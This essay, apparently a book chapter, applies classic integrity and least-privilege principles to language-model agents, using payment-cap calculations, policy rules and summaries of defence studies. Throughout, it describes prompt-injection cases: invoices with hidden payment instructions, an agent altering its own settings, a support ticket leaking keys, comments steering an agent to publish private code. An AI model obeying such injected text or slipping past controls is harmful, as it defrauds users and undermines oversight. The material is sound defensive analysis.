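In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial security. Military systems were designed mainly to keep secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error, so they mainly need to control who can change data and how. A workshop met that October to discuss their paper, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summed up their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

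A well-formed transaction is an approved procedure that takes records from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, the classic example, a clerk who changes one account must make a matching change in another. Under Clark and Wilson's model, a clerk receives permission to run particular procedures on particular records but cannot edit the records directly. A procedure that accepts outside data must either convert every input into a valid record or reject it.

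Separation of duty divides a process between people. To buy something, a company authorises an order, records the delivery, records the invoice and authorises payment. An employee who can do all of this alone can order from a company that does not exist and pay it. If a different person handles each step, the fraud requires several people to conspire. Clark and Wilson also required that whoever certifies a procedure be unable to run it. The coding agent Amp, by contrast, could change the rules it acted under. It could edit its own settings file, so an attacker's text could make it add malicious commands to the list of commands that ran automatically.

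### A model that proposes payments

Suppose a company uses a model to read suppliers' invoices and propose payments. Under Clark and Wilson's model, everything the model writes counts as outside data. The approved payment procedure could then work as follows:

1. The model submits an invoice number and nothing else.
2. Ordinary code takes the supplier's bank account from the company's supplier records.
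3. The code confirms that an order exists, that the warehouse has recorded the delivery, that the amount matches the order and that nobody has paid the invoice already.
4. If any check fails, the code rejects the proposal. Otherwise it passes the payment to a second party for approval.

An invoice might contain hidden instructions to pay a different account. These may well mislead the model, but the procedure has no field for an account number. The worst the model can do through this procedure is propose a genuine invoice too early or leave one out.

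Limiting a model's role in payments only works if the model has no other relevant duties. If it can also update supplier records, an email saying "our bank details have changed" may be enough to redirect the next payment. If it can record deliveries as well, it may be able to complete a purchase from a company that does not exist. Each permission may look reasonable on its own in an access list, so someone has to review them together.

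The second party also needs evidence that did not come from the model. A manager who approves payments using only the model's summaries cannot tell whether the goods arrived. A warehouse record provides that evidence because someone there saw the delivery.

An agent's task may involve several transactions, and a mistake may only become apparent near the end. *Cordon* (2026) therefore treats the whole task as one transaction. It holds back irreversible effects until the work passes validation, and restores whatever it can if the work fails.

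### A test of divided duties

Jing's study measures how much it helps to divide duties among components. In the system it tests, a planner drafts actions, a policy gate written in ordinary code checks them, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. For comparison, Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had each one judge 150 cases five times. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8 per cent of the disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra all of them.

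For these figures, Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that the agent would approve its own request. Fewer attacks would have succeeded if a careful person had answered instead, but the assumption is realistic for an agent that runs unattended and can answer its own questions.

By the same count, the gate and its related checks reduced successful attacks from 98.3 to 30.8 per cent, and a sandbox (restrictions imposed by the operating system) reduced them further to 7.7 per cent. However, the full system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks. Jing traced these refusals to a mismatch between the folders the gate allowed the agent to use and those the sandbox allowed. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns of a worse possibility, in which one layer of defence weakens another.

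Jing built both the system and the attacks, and excluded cases in which several agents work together to evade the rules. The results therefore support putting ordinary code between a model and its privileges, but they provide little evidence about dividing duties among several models, which may approve each other's requests.

### Where the fit is poor

Applying least privilege requires knowing what a program is for. The developer of a phone app, for example, can request permissions that fit its purpose, and a reviewer can examine the code to see whether it needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a general-purpose agent has no fixed program to examine. Its task arrives as a sentence, such as a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their work. For that task, the agent needs to open the issue's page and write in the comment box, but it needs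 nothing else in the user's account.

Suppose the user next asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs write access, so its permissions should change. The software could clear the agent's context and set permissions from the new request alone, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the software keeps the context, it also keeps comments that strangers wrote on the page, and those comments might influence the new permissions if a model sets them.

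A user with no security training may also have to set the permissions because there is no developer to do it. Christodorescu and colleagues quote OpenAI's advice to "enable only the connectors needed for the current task", which leaves the user to apply least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to make errors when they had to translate their aims into a very different language of permissions. Experts can also choose convenience over security. In one attack on the code editor Cursor, a malicious support ticket got the agent to leak secret keys, but only if a programmer had switched off the approval step or turned on automatic running.

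Economy of mechanism and open design are hard to apply to language models. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small enough to inspect line by line, because normal use does not reveal their flaws. They wanted designs to be public so that many reviewers could inspect them. A language model has billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read them to find out how it will respond to every text. Publishing them makes the model open in one sense, but reviewers learn far less from them than from the source code of an ordinary program.

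Saltzer and Schroeder also considered estimating how much work an attacker would need to defeat a mechanism. A four-letter password, for example, has 456,976 possibilities. They thought such estimates rarely suited computer protection, because systematic attempts often could not succeed and the attacker had to wait for a fault. A model that enforces its own limits is more like the password, because more attempts produce more successes.

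Designers can avoid much of this second problem by keeping models out of the protection mechanism. Jing's gate and its supporting code came to 1,635 lines, with 17 rules, which a person can read in a day or two. Testing still found four defects in the system that design review had missed, so even a mechanism small enough to inspect needs adversarial testing.

### Do the principles carry over?

Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should explicitly adopt the established principles when they deploy agents at scale. As an example, they propose AgentSandbox, which gives each task to a temporary agent with only the data and tools it needs. A separate, permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. In their AgentDojo test with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 4.34 per cent of the time on average. Without a defence, the average across the four simulated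 workplaces was about 44 per cent. (The paper's text gives 58.84 per cent, but that is the share of user tasks completed under attack.) With no attack, the protected agent completed 82 per cent of tasks and the unprotected one completed 83.81 per cent.

The test shows that restricting tools and data can stop a known attack with little loss of usefulness. But it used one fixed attack, and many defences with similar scores have failed once attackers adapted to them. The component that is supposed to enforce least privilege is also a language model, prompted to decide which tools to allow. Zhang and colleagues base their broader claim, that the principles will secure agents, on the principles' history of helping to secure the web and mobile apps.

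Christodorescu and colleagues argue that applying secure-design principles to agents requires new research. They want languages for writing permissions that software can reason about, reliable ways to derive permissions from a request, and methods for tracking information as it passes through a model. They call achieving provable security on top of a probabilistic component a "challenging—perhaps impossible—task". The paper reports no experiments, so this is their judgement of where the difficulties lie.

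Their evidence, eleven attacks on real products, partly supports the other side. By their account, six of the attacks violated least privilege, and several would have been much harder if the product had followed the old advice. But all eleven also involved information going where it should not, which none of the eight principles addresses directly. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed controlling information after its release, which they called "putting strings on information", and found that systems that did this were rare and incomplete. Security researchers have since developed the idea, for example by assigning integrity levels to data, but it is hard to apply when a model mixes all its inputs.

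The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that traditional principles can stop many attacks, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that permissions written by hand cannot keep up with changing tasks. They differ mainly over whether a model can write the permissions. Zhang and colleagues let a model do it and improve its prompts based on the results, while Christodorescu and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

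*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of Progent, which uses ordinary code to check tool calls against least-privilege rules but lets a model write and update the rules. With a small open model as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack designed to trick the model that wrote the rules did no better, at 2.6 per cent, but Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, say their attack may have been weak.

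Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, though the reduction varied between workplaces. In the simulated bank, the completion rate stayed at 31.9 per cent while successful attacks fell from 19.0 to 1.9 per cent. In Slack, the completion rate fell from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent. The test used only eight user tasks per workplace, so this difference may not hold with more tasks. One plausible explanation is that a bank has a small set of well-defined operations, while an agent doing office work in Slack uses messages, files and web pages that nobody can list beforehand.

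An organisation may be able to avoid some unsolved research problems by giving an assistant a narrow task. If the assistant only matches invoices to orders, a developer can write its permissions much as they would for any other program. Developers can't do this for an assistant that accepts any request from any employee, because there is not yet a reliable way to derive permissions from the wording of a request. Until there is, such an assistant will tend to have either too few permissions to be useful or too many to be safe.

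## Deciding how much authority to grant

Even when a task is narrow enough for a developer to write its permissions, someone has to decide how much to permit. An assistant that pays bills could have a limit of £50 or £5,000, and could be allowed to pay anyone or only the electricity company. One way to choose is David C's 2023 worst-case test, in which the organisation works out the most damage the assistant could do, then reduces its authority until that damage would be tolerable.

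### A worst-case procedure

1. List every action open to the component, including actions it could cause through other programs and people.
2. Assume that an attacker chooses which actions to take, in what order and with what values.
3. Estimate the largest loss the attacker could cause before somebody noticed and stopped it.
4. If that loss is too large, remove or cap an action and repeat the estimate.

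The list has to cover all the authority the agent actually has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes the agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and any service that will act on its behalf, and warns that listing only the tools named in the prompt will miss some of this authority. In one incident it discusses, a database and its backups were lost together because a single identity had access to both. A worst-case estimate that assumed the backups could be restored would have been far too low.

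Banks normally weigh a loss by its likelihood. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this to agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius" (how many records, accounts or pounds it can reach). But the paper concedes that the probability is hard to estimate, because harmful actions are rare and attackers try to make past estimates wrong. An organisation has much more control over severity and reach, so it makes sense to assume that an attacker will succeed in choosing the agent's actions and to limit the harm those actions can do.

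Companies do not usually limit their staff's authority to what the company could comfortably lose. A finance clerk, for example, may be able to steal far more than that. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that companies can tolerate this because professional obligations, supervision and the prospect of dismissal or prosecution also restrain the clerk. An agent does not face those consequences, so companies have to rely more on limiting its authority.

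Sometimes no set of caps can keep the possible loss tolerable and the assistant useful. The organisation should then do without the model. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision process at the oil company ExxonMobil that lowers an agent's permitted autonomy until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at the lowest level, the company should redesign the application instead of deploying it. Doing without a model is also worth considering before the other options. For example, a standing order can pay the rent every month and is not vulnerable to prompt injection.

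### From reading to acting freely

An organisation can usually reduce an assistant's authority without removing it altogether. For payments, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What the assistant may do | What an attacker could still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Answer questions about past payments | A false answer or a phishing message |
| Drafting | Write out payment details for the customer to enter | A wrong account number that the customer copies |
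| Proposing | Submit a payment that waits for approval | A fraudulent payment, if the approver misses it |
| Acting within a cap | Make payments within limits that code enforces | Losses up to those limits |
| Acting freely | Pay any amount to anyone | The loss of the whole balance |

Drafting and proposing both leave the decision to a person. But a proposal takes effect with a click, whereas the customer has to carry out the steps in a draft themselves. Even read access has risks, because the model can repeat private information it has seen wherever its output goes.

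Each operation should have its own level of autonomy. An assistant might label transactions freely, pay existing bills up to a cap, and propose payments to new payees without being able to make them. A single level for the whole assistant would hide these differences.

Graded scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operating the agent to observing it, and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capabilities.

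Two ExxonMobil systems show this separation in practice. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues judged it capable of open-ended work alone, but the company requires supervision because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can plan and use tools, but it may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. In both cases, the level of authority depended on whether the company could check and reverse the result. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often either system made mistakes, so the examples don't show that the company chose the right levels.

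A cap limits a system's authority only if it holds when the model doesn't follow it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of academic trading systems built on language models, found that none of the released systems enforced a loss limit outside the model. Without that enforcement, a loss limit is only advice to the model, and the system has not reached the step of acting within a cap.

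### A payment assistant with a £1,200 limit

Suppose a customer has £8,000 in an account and lets an assistant pay bills. Code limits each payment to £200 and allows three a day. The customer checks the account often enough to notice misuse after two days and can then stop the assistant. If an attacker takes control of every payment, the largest loss is:

£200 per payment × 3 payments a day × 2 days = £1,200

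This is 15 per cent of the balance. If the customer could not tolerate losing £1,200, there are several ways to reduce it, and removing any one of the limits makes it much larger:

| Change to the original limits | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| None | £1,200 |
| Limit each payment to £50 | £300 |
| Allow one payment a day | £400 |
| Notice after one day | £600 |
| Notice after a week | £4,200 |
| Remove the limit on each payment | £8,000 |
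| Remove the limit on payments per day | £8,000 |
| Never notice | £8,000, on the 14th day |

Without a daily limit, the £200 cap just means the attacker has to make 40 payments, which software can do in minutes. Noticing the attack within a day may not help, because the attacker can make all three payments at once. Faster detection would reduce the loss below £600 only if the bank also delayed the payments.

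The largest possible loss also depends on how the system counts daily payments. If the count resets at midnight, an attacker who starts at ten to midnight on Monday can make three payments that night, three on Tuesday and three on Wednesday, taking £1,800 within two days. Counting payments over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

The two-day figure also should not depend on the assistant. If the customer learns about payments from the assistant's summaries, an attacker may be able to keep fraudulent payments out of those summaries. The bank's ordinary software should send payment notifications, and the assistant should have no way to turn them off or raise its own limits.

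Unlike the other caps, a rule that the assistant can pay only people the customer has already approved stops a thief who isn't on the list from getting any money. An attacker could still get the assistant to pay the landlord £1,200 too early, which is annoying but probably recoverable.

How easily money can be recovered may also depend on how it was sent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that a card payment can often be reversed through the card company, whereas many transfers cannot. It is therefore safer to plan with the full £1,200 at risk, before any recovery.

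The sum leaves out any harm done outside the payment system. An assistant that reads transactions knows where the customer shops, what they earn and perhaps which clinic they visit. A payment cap does not limit the harm from leaking this information, and a refund does not make it private again. The sum also omits knock-on costs, such as those of a mortgage payment the customer misses because £1,200 has gone.

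For the bank, the most serious omission is that the same attack may work on many customers at once. If 10,000 customers use the assistant with these limits, their largest combined loss is £12 million. The bank therefore needs its own cap on all payments the assistant starts. A cap of £60,000 a day, for example, would reduce the two-day total to £120,000. However, an attacker could use up this allowance and block everyone's genuine payments.

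Caps can also fail when an agent delegates work. If it can create five helpers, each with a fresh allowance of three payments a day, the daily limit becomes fifteen or more. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this by counting what an agent has already used against its helpers' budgets. An attacker who takes over a helper can then act only within that helper's scope and the remaining budget.

### Authority spread across several agents

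The payment sum works because there is one assistant with one kind of dangerous action. In a company with dozens of agents, the hard part is finding out what they could do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to calculate this. It extends least privilege, which examines the permissions each identity holds, to the actions an agent could bring about by influencing other agents.

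The calculation starts with a tree of the company's resources, which divides the whole company into divisions, then departments, then individual records. The blast radius of two actions, *a* and *b*, measures how far apart their resources are in this tree:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources (0 for the company as a whole), and *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. If both actions concern the same resource, the distance is zero. In Parisel's example, with *F* at 1.75, two actions on different records in one finance department are about 0.014 apart. An action in finance and one in engineering are about 0.22 apart, and two in separate divisions are 0.875 apart.

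One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The method records this as a link when the distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold that the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy then includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach through such links. A system meets the standard of least autonomy if three things are true:

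- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a set limit.
- The company has explicitly authorised every link.
- No agents can combine to defeat an approval or to join areas that policy keeps separate.

For instance, one agent requests the release of a file and writes the supporting evidence, while another reads the evidence and decides. Each stays within its limit, but the method flags the pair because the requester can influence the approver. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately might miss this.

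However, the method finds the pair only because the two agents also have permissions in distant parts of the company. If both worked only in the same finance department, the largest distance between their actions would be about 0.014, below the example's threshold of about 0.22, and the method would find no link to examine. Fraud often happens within one department, for example between an agent that records deliveries and one that pays invoices. Parisel leaves such local interactions to ordinary controls, but a company could also lower the threshold and accept more warnings.

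The distance does not measure the damage an action can do. Reading a record and deleting it have a distance of zero because both concern the same resource. The model also does not include financial loss. It could help a company with the first step of the worst-case procedure by finding combinations of actions that a simple list would miss, but somebody would still have to estimate the financial loss from each combination.

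AuthorityLens, the framework that Chen and colleagues used to compare coding agents, starts from outcomes instead and summarises a system in three figures:

- System Authority is the share of listed outcomes that the system can reach at all.
- Authority Separation is the average number of participants that those outcomes require, counting the smallest sufficient group for each.
- Principal Authority measures one participant's power. It scores 1 for an outcome the participant can cause alone, ½ if one other participant must help and ⅓ if two must, averaged over all the listed outcomes.

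In Codex's approval mode, for example, the assistant can cause 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 with one other participant. Its Principal Authority is therefore (318 + 279/2) ÷ 599, or 0.764. With Full Access, its Principal Authority is 1.

| Coding agent and mode | Outcomes within reach, of 599 | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
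| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with a reviewing model | 552 | 1.993 |

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. Its Default mode requires the user to confirm 473 of the 552 outcomes, while Yolo mode requires confirmation for only seven. The system can do the same things in both modes, which differ only in how many outcomes need the user's approval. Its planning mode removes the agent's access to shell commands and leaves only 76 outcomes within reach, so for someone carrying out the worst-case procedure, it removes actions rather than adding an approval.

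The table also shows a weakness of the measure. Yolo mode with a reviewing model scores higher than Default mode with a human, although the same injected text might fool both models. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer equally, however careful or independent, and every outcome equally, so deleting an unimportant file counts as much as reading a file of passwords. The figures are better for checking what a change of settings does than for deciding whether a system is safe.

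Adding agents can also give more participants power without adding any checks. A helper that Codex creates has the same Principal Authority as the original assistant, because it can cause the same outcomes. A new participant reduces what the others can do alone only if its agreement is *necessary*.

### Authority that expires

A fixed set of permissions has to cover the most demanding task an agent might receive, so it is too broad for most others. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows more when it needs them. The owner sets an outer limit on the agent's permissions. Separate rules, called the ceiling, forbid dangerous combinations, however much budget the agent has left.

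Borrowed permissions expire, and the agent uses up units from a budget for every minute it holds them. In the proposal's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and changing settings 9. The rate also depends on how many of three things the agent has: text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. Having one multiplies the rate by 1.5, having two multiplies it by 3, and the ceiling forbids having all three. The session stays labeled with the ones it has had even after a permission expires, because the model may still have the private data in its context.

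The agent can see the prices, so it can choose a cheaper plan. In the example, it has to repair failing software. It borrows read access to find the fault, then write access for six minutes to fix it, at a total cost of 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack that uses a public comment to instruct the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private code store after another, and the price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. Its budget does not cover a ninth store, and when the budget runs out about ten minutes later, the agent loses access to the first eight. By then it has held them for between 11 and 18 minutes, which is ample time to read them. The ceiling, not the budget, prevented the theft by blocking the agent's attempts to publish the code.

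The same idea could limit payments. An allowance that starts at £600 and refills at £200 a day would let an attacker take at most £1,000 in two days. The limit holds even if the model ignores the prices, as long as every payment has to go through the software that keeps the budget. The proposal limits exposure rather than harm, and Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring separate approval for each one. Whether agents would respond to the prices is untested.

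### How much evidence justifies wider authority?

After a few weeks without a mistake, it is tempting to raise the cap. How much a clean record proves can be calculated. If an agent fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that still gives a clean record at least a 5 per cent chance is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*

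If a model completes n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result often called the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 100 failures in 10,000 actions. If each failure were a wrong payment of £200, they would cost £20,000.

Ten clean runs prove very little. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean approvals are consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent. This doesn't mean that the next action has a 25.9 per cent chance of failing, only that ten runs cannot rule out an agent that fails about a quarter of the time. They work for a company that makes software for controlling agents, but anyone can check the arithmetic:

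| Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Average approvals needed if the true rate is at this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

The last column is much larger because their system returns the count to zero whenever a person rejects an action. An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time will eventually reach 59 clean runs by luck, after 392 approvals on average. If the count can restart without limit, the 95 per cent figure no longer describes the chance of catching such an agent. An organisation can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand and counting every failure. One failure in about 475 runs supports the same 1 per cent limit as none in 300.

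Even at a low failure rate of 0.5 per cent, 1,000 unattended actions will produce five failures on average. Taneja and Weber also point out that reviewed runs are a biased sample. If people rejected the agent's bad proposals during the trial, the record measures how well the agent and reviewers performed together, but the agent will act without those reviewers once it has wider authority.

A better trial would measure what the agent would have done alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' verdicts on answers from a pilot to compare rules for releasing answers without review. It selects the rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers below a set limit, with a stated level of confidence. An organisation can then widen authority for the cases the agent handles well and keep reviewing the rest.

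Some actions should never run unattended, however good the agent's record. In Taneja and Weber's scheme, 13 of the 33 kinds of action can never do so, including destructive commands and changes to access rights. An agent that has behaved well many times can still make a mistake that cannot be undone. National agencies recommend gradual deployment, but that process does not have to end with full authority.

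### When a clean record stops applying

Besides a clean record, the rule of three requires runs that are independent and come from the same conditions in which the agent will operate (*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, 2026). Attackers violate the second requirement because they choose the conditions. If nobody attacked an assistant during its 300 runs, its record is almost no evidence of how it will behave under attack. An attacker could also wait until the trial is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a stricter test cannot remove this risk unless monitoring continues after the trial.

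Testing with deliberate attacks helps only against attacks that resemble the tests. A clean record can therefore justify wider authority with respect to honest mistakes, but it cannot replace an estimate of the worst-case harm, which should remain tolerable even with the wider authority.

A model update undermines the trial evidence, because that evidence came from the old model. The new model may be better on average and still fail on something the old one handled. Repeating the trial can be slow. At ten reviewed tasks a day, 300 runs take a month, so an organisation whose supplier changes the model every month would never finish. It could ask the supplier to keep each version unchanged for longer, run both versions on the same stored tasks, or keep the cap on the model's authority low enough that it doesn't need the evidence.

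*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* would make this reassessment automatic. Its system records which evidence supports each part of an agent's authority and checks that evidence again when the model, instructions, tools or memory change. Evidence can also become invalid when the agent hasn't changed. If a trading agent's tests assumed a calm market, a sudden crash may invalidate them, and the system could then stop the agent from placing orders freely and limit it to smaller positions, orders that need approval, or recommendations. New evidence can restore the authority, but only up to the limit its owner has set.

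A reduction in authority also has to apply to actions already in progress. Suppose a trading agent gets permission for an order, and the market crashes while the order waits in a queue. Each change in authority gets a new version number, so an order approved under version 41 fails the final check once version 42 is in force. The paper's test used a simulated broker, which shows that the mechanism can work but not that an organisation could keep track of all the evidence in a larger system.

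### Are the models of 2026 too capable for these limits?

People who use today's models might reasonably consider David C's 2023 comparison of language models with beta software outdated. An agent that can complete long tasks loses much of its value if it has to stop for permission every few minutes. Tight limits can also cause mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company that found overly narrow permissions left agents working from incomplete information, although broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences.

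This objection holds for accidental mistakes. If an organisation restricted an assistant in 2024 because the assistant misread one invoice in ten, and its successor misreads one in a thousand, the organisation should reconsider the restriction. But the objection also assumes that a model that is better at its work is harder to manipulate, which isn't necessarily true.

Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack in their public competition. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, with malicious instructions hidden in places such as files and terminal output. Attack success ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent across the models. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were somewhat harder to attack, but the correlation was only −0.28. It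 explains about 8 per cent of the variation between models, and with 19 models it could easily be chance.

The two studies show that a buyer cannot infer a model's resistance from its general ability and has to test it separately. They do not rule out that capability makes a difference. Both included older models, and developers have since made their best models considerably more resistant.

Greater capability can also increase the damage from a successful attack. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out that attackers can use permissions and tools that an agent normally leaves idle. A weak model might fail to work out how to use them, which provides some accidental protection that a better model removes.

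In the payment example, a successful attack can take £1,200 under the original limits, however capable the bank's model is. A better model should make fewer wrong payments and resist more attacks, which may be a good reason for the customer to accept a higher cap.

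## Enforcing the limits with permissions and credentials

Software outside the model must enforce limits such as the £200 cap on each payment. This software, called the policy decision point, allows or refuses each requested action according to written rules. It relies on the application to intercept every tool call, and on a service that issues credentials, which are digital keys that other systems accept as proof that a request is authorised.

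### One payment, from request to record

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant to pay an £84 electricity bill.

1. The model proposes a tool call that names the payment tool, the electricity company and £84.
2. The application intercepts the call and adds facts that the model did not supply, such as which customer is logged in, which agent is asking and how many payments it has made in the last 24 hours.
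3. The policy decision point compares the identities, the tool, its arguments (the values in the call) and the context with its rules, and allows the payment.
4. A credential service issues a token that works only for this payment and expires after a minute. The application holds the token, and the model never sees it.
5. The payment service checks the token and sends the money.
6. The application records the request, the rule that allowed it and the result.

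If the policy decision point denies the request, no token is issued. The model receives an error message with the reason, so it can try something else or tell the customer.

The facts in step 2 have to come from outside the model. If the figure for past spending comes from the model, an attacker who controls the model also controls that figure, and even good rules will produce a bad decision. The check must also run outside the model, because injected text can change what a model writes but not how a program that never interprets the text compares 201 with 200.

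Complete mediation also requires the check to run on every call, because the agent may have read something new since the last one. Common tools for building agents leave this check to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit, and found that by default they control which tools an agent has but don't check the values in each call. With those defaults, an agent with a payment tool could pay any amount to anyone.

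*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between checking each call against an agent's permissions and removing permissions the agent no longer needs. An assistant might need a customer's tax records for one afternoon and still have permission to read them a month later. Even a perfect check would allow any later request, because the permission is still in place. Short-lived tokens do not solve this if the agent can keep requesting new ones, so the permission also needs an expiry date.

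### A short policy for a payment tool

The rules for the assistant might look like this:

```
refuse any call that no rule allows

forbid send_payment
    when amount > 200
forbid send_payment
    when payments_in_last_24_hours >= 3
allow send_payment
    when amount > 0
    and currency = "GBP"
    and payee in approved_payees
allow read_transactions
    when account = customer_account
```

The software applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules, so a payment of £201 to the electricity company fails even though the company is on the list of payees. A payment of £50 to a stranger fails because no rule allows it. The customer edits the list in the bank's app, and the assistant has no tool that can change it.

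If the software doesn't check that the amount is above zero, a negative payment might move money in the wrong direction. The daily count can also fail if two requests arrive together, because the software may count only two earlier payments for each and approve both. The software should therefore reserve a place in the count before it approves a payment.

Under these rules, the assistant could still send £200 to anyone on the list, even though the customer asked for a payment of £84 to one company. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, distinguish access control, which sets standing boundaries, from authorisation, which concerns what a user has delegated for a particular task. In their example, a $500 limit does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. To prevent such overreach, a person or a system has to write rules for each task.

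### Where a system can narrow privilege

A system can narrow an agent's privilege at five levels. For the electricity bill, they could work as follows:

| Level | What the system decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the agent can see | Tools for bills and payments, but none for loans |
| Current step | Whether this step needs the tool | No payment tool while the assistant is reading the bill |
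| Arguments | Which values the call may contain | The electricity company and £84 |
| Returned data | How much information comes back | The amount and due date, without the rest of the statement |
| Delegation | What the agent may pass to another agent | A helper that compares tariffs can read energy use but cannot pay |

Hiding the payment tool from the assistant prevents every payment, but when the tool is available, the assistant can still pay the wrong payee. Limiting the tool's arguments, for example to approved payees, addresses this risk. Limiting how much of a bank statement a tool returns reduces the private data the assistant can leak. It also keeps some strangers' messages, which may contain hostile text, out of the assistant's prompt.

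### Rules written by a model

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write rules much like the ones above. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The model writes the first set of rules from this request alone, and they permit only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require another tool. The legitimate and malicious reasons for wider permissions both reach the agent as text in an email.

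Progent lets a model propose new rules as the task goes on, but ordinary code decides whether they take effect. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A new policy can take effect without approval only if it allows no call that the old one refused. A solver, a program that can check this for all possible values at once, looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen beforehand. Replacing one permitted recipient with another therefore needs approval, even though the number of recipients stays the same.

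Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, the test set in simulated workplaces, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another test, ASB. In both tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low figures show how well the model wrote rules against these particular attacks. Rules written from the user's request alone, with no later changes, had already reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, that figure fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to do.

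*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver prevents this only if whoever reviews the expansion refuses it. The paper also points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does nothing about harmful text. If the rules allow a Slack message to the user, the message can still contain a lie.

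Shi and colleagues report that Progent largely preserved the agent's usefulness. In an outside test, Narisetty and colleagues found a much larger loss of usefulness, but they used a smaller model and few tasks.

### Permissions from the services themselves

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does not use models to write the rules. It starts from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app access to an online account without sharing the password. A service that uses OAuth offers scopes, such as permission to read a calendar, and documents which operations each scope allows.

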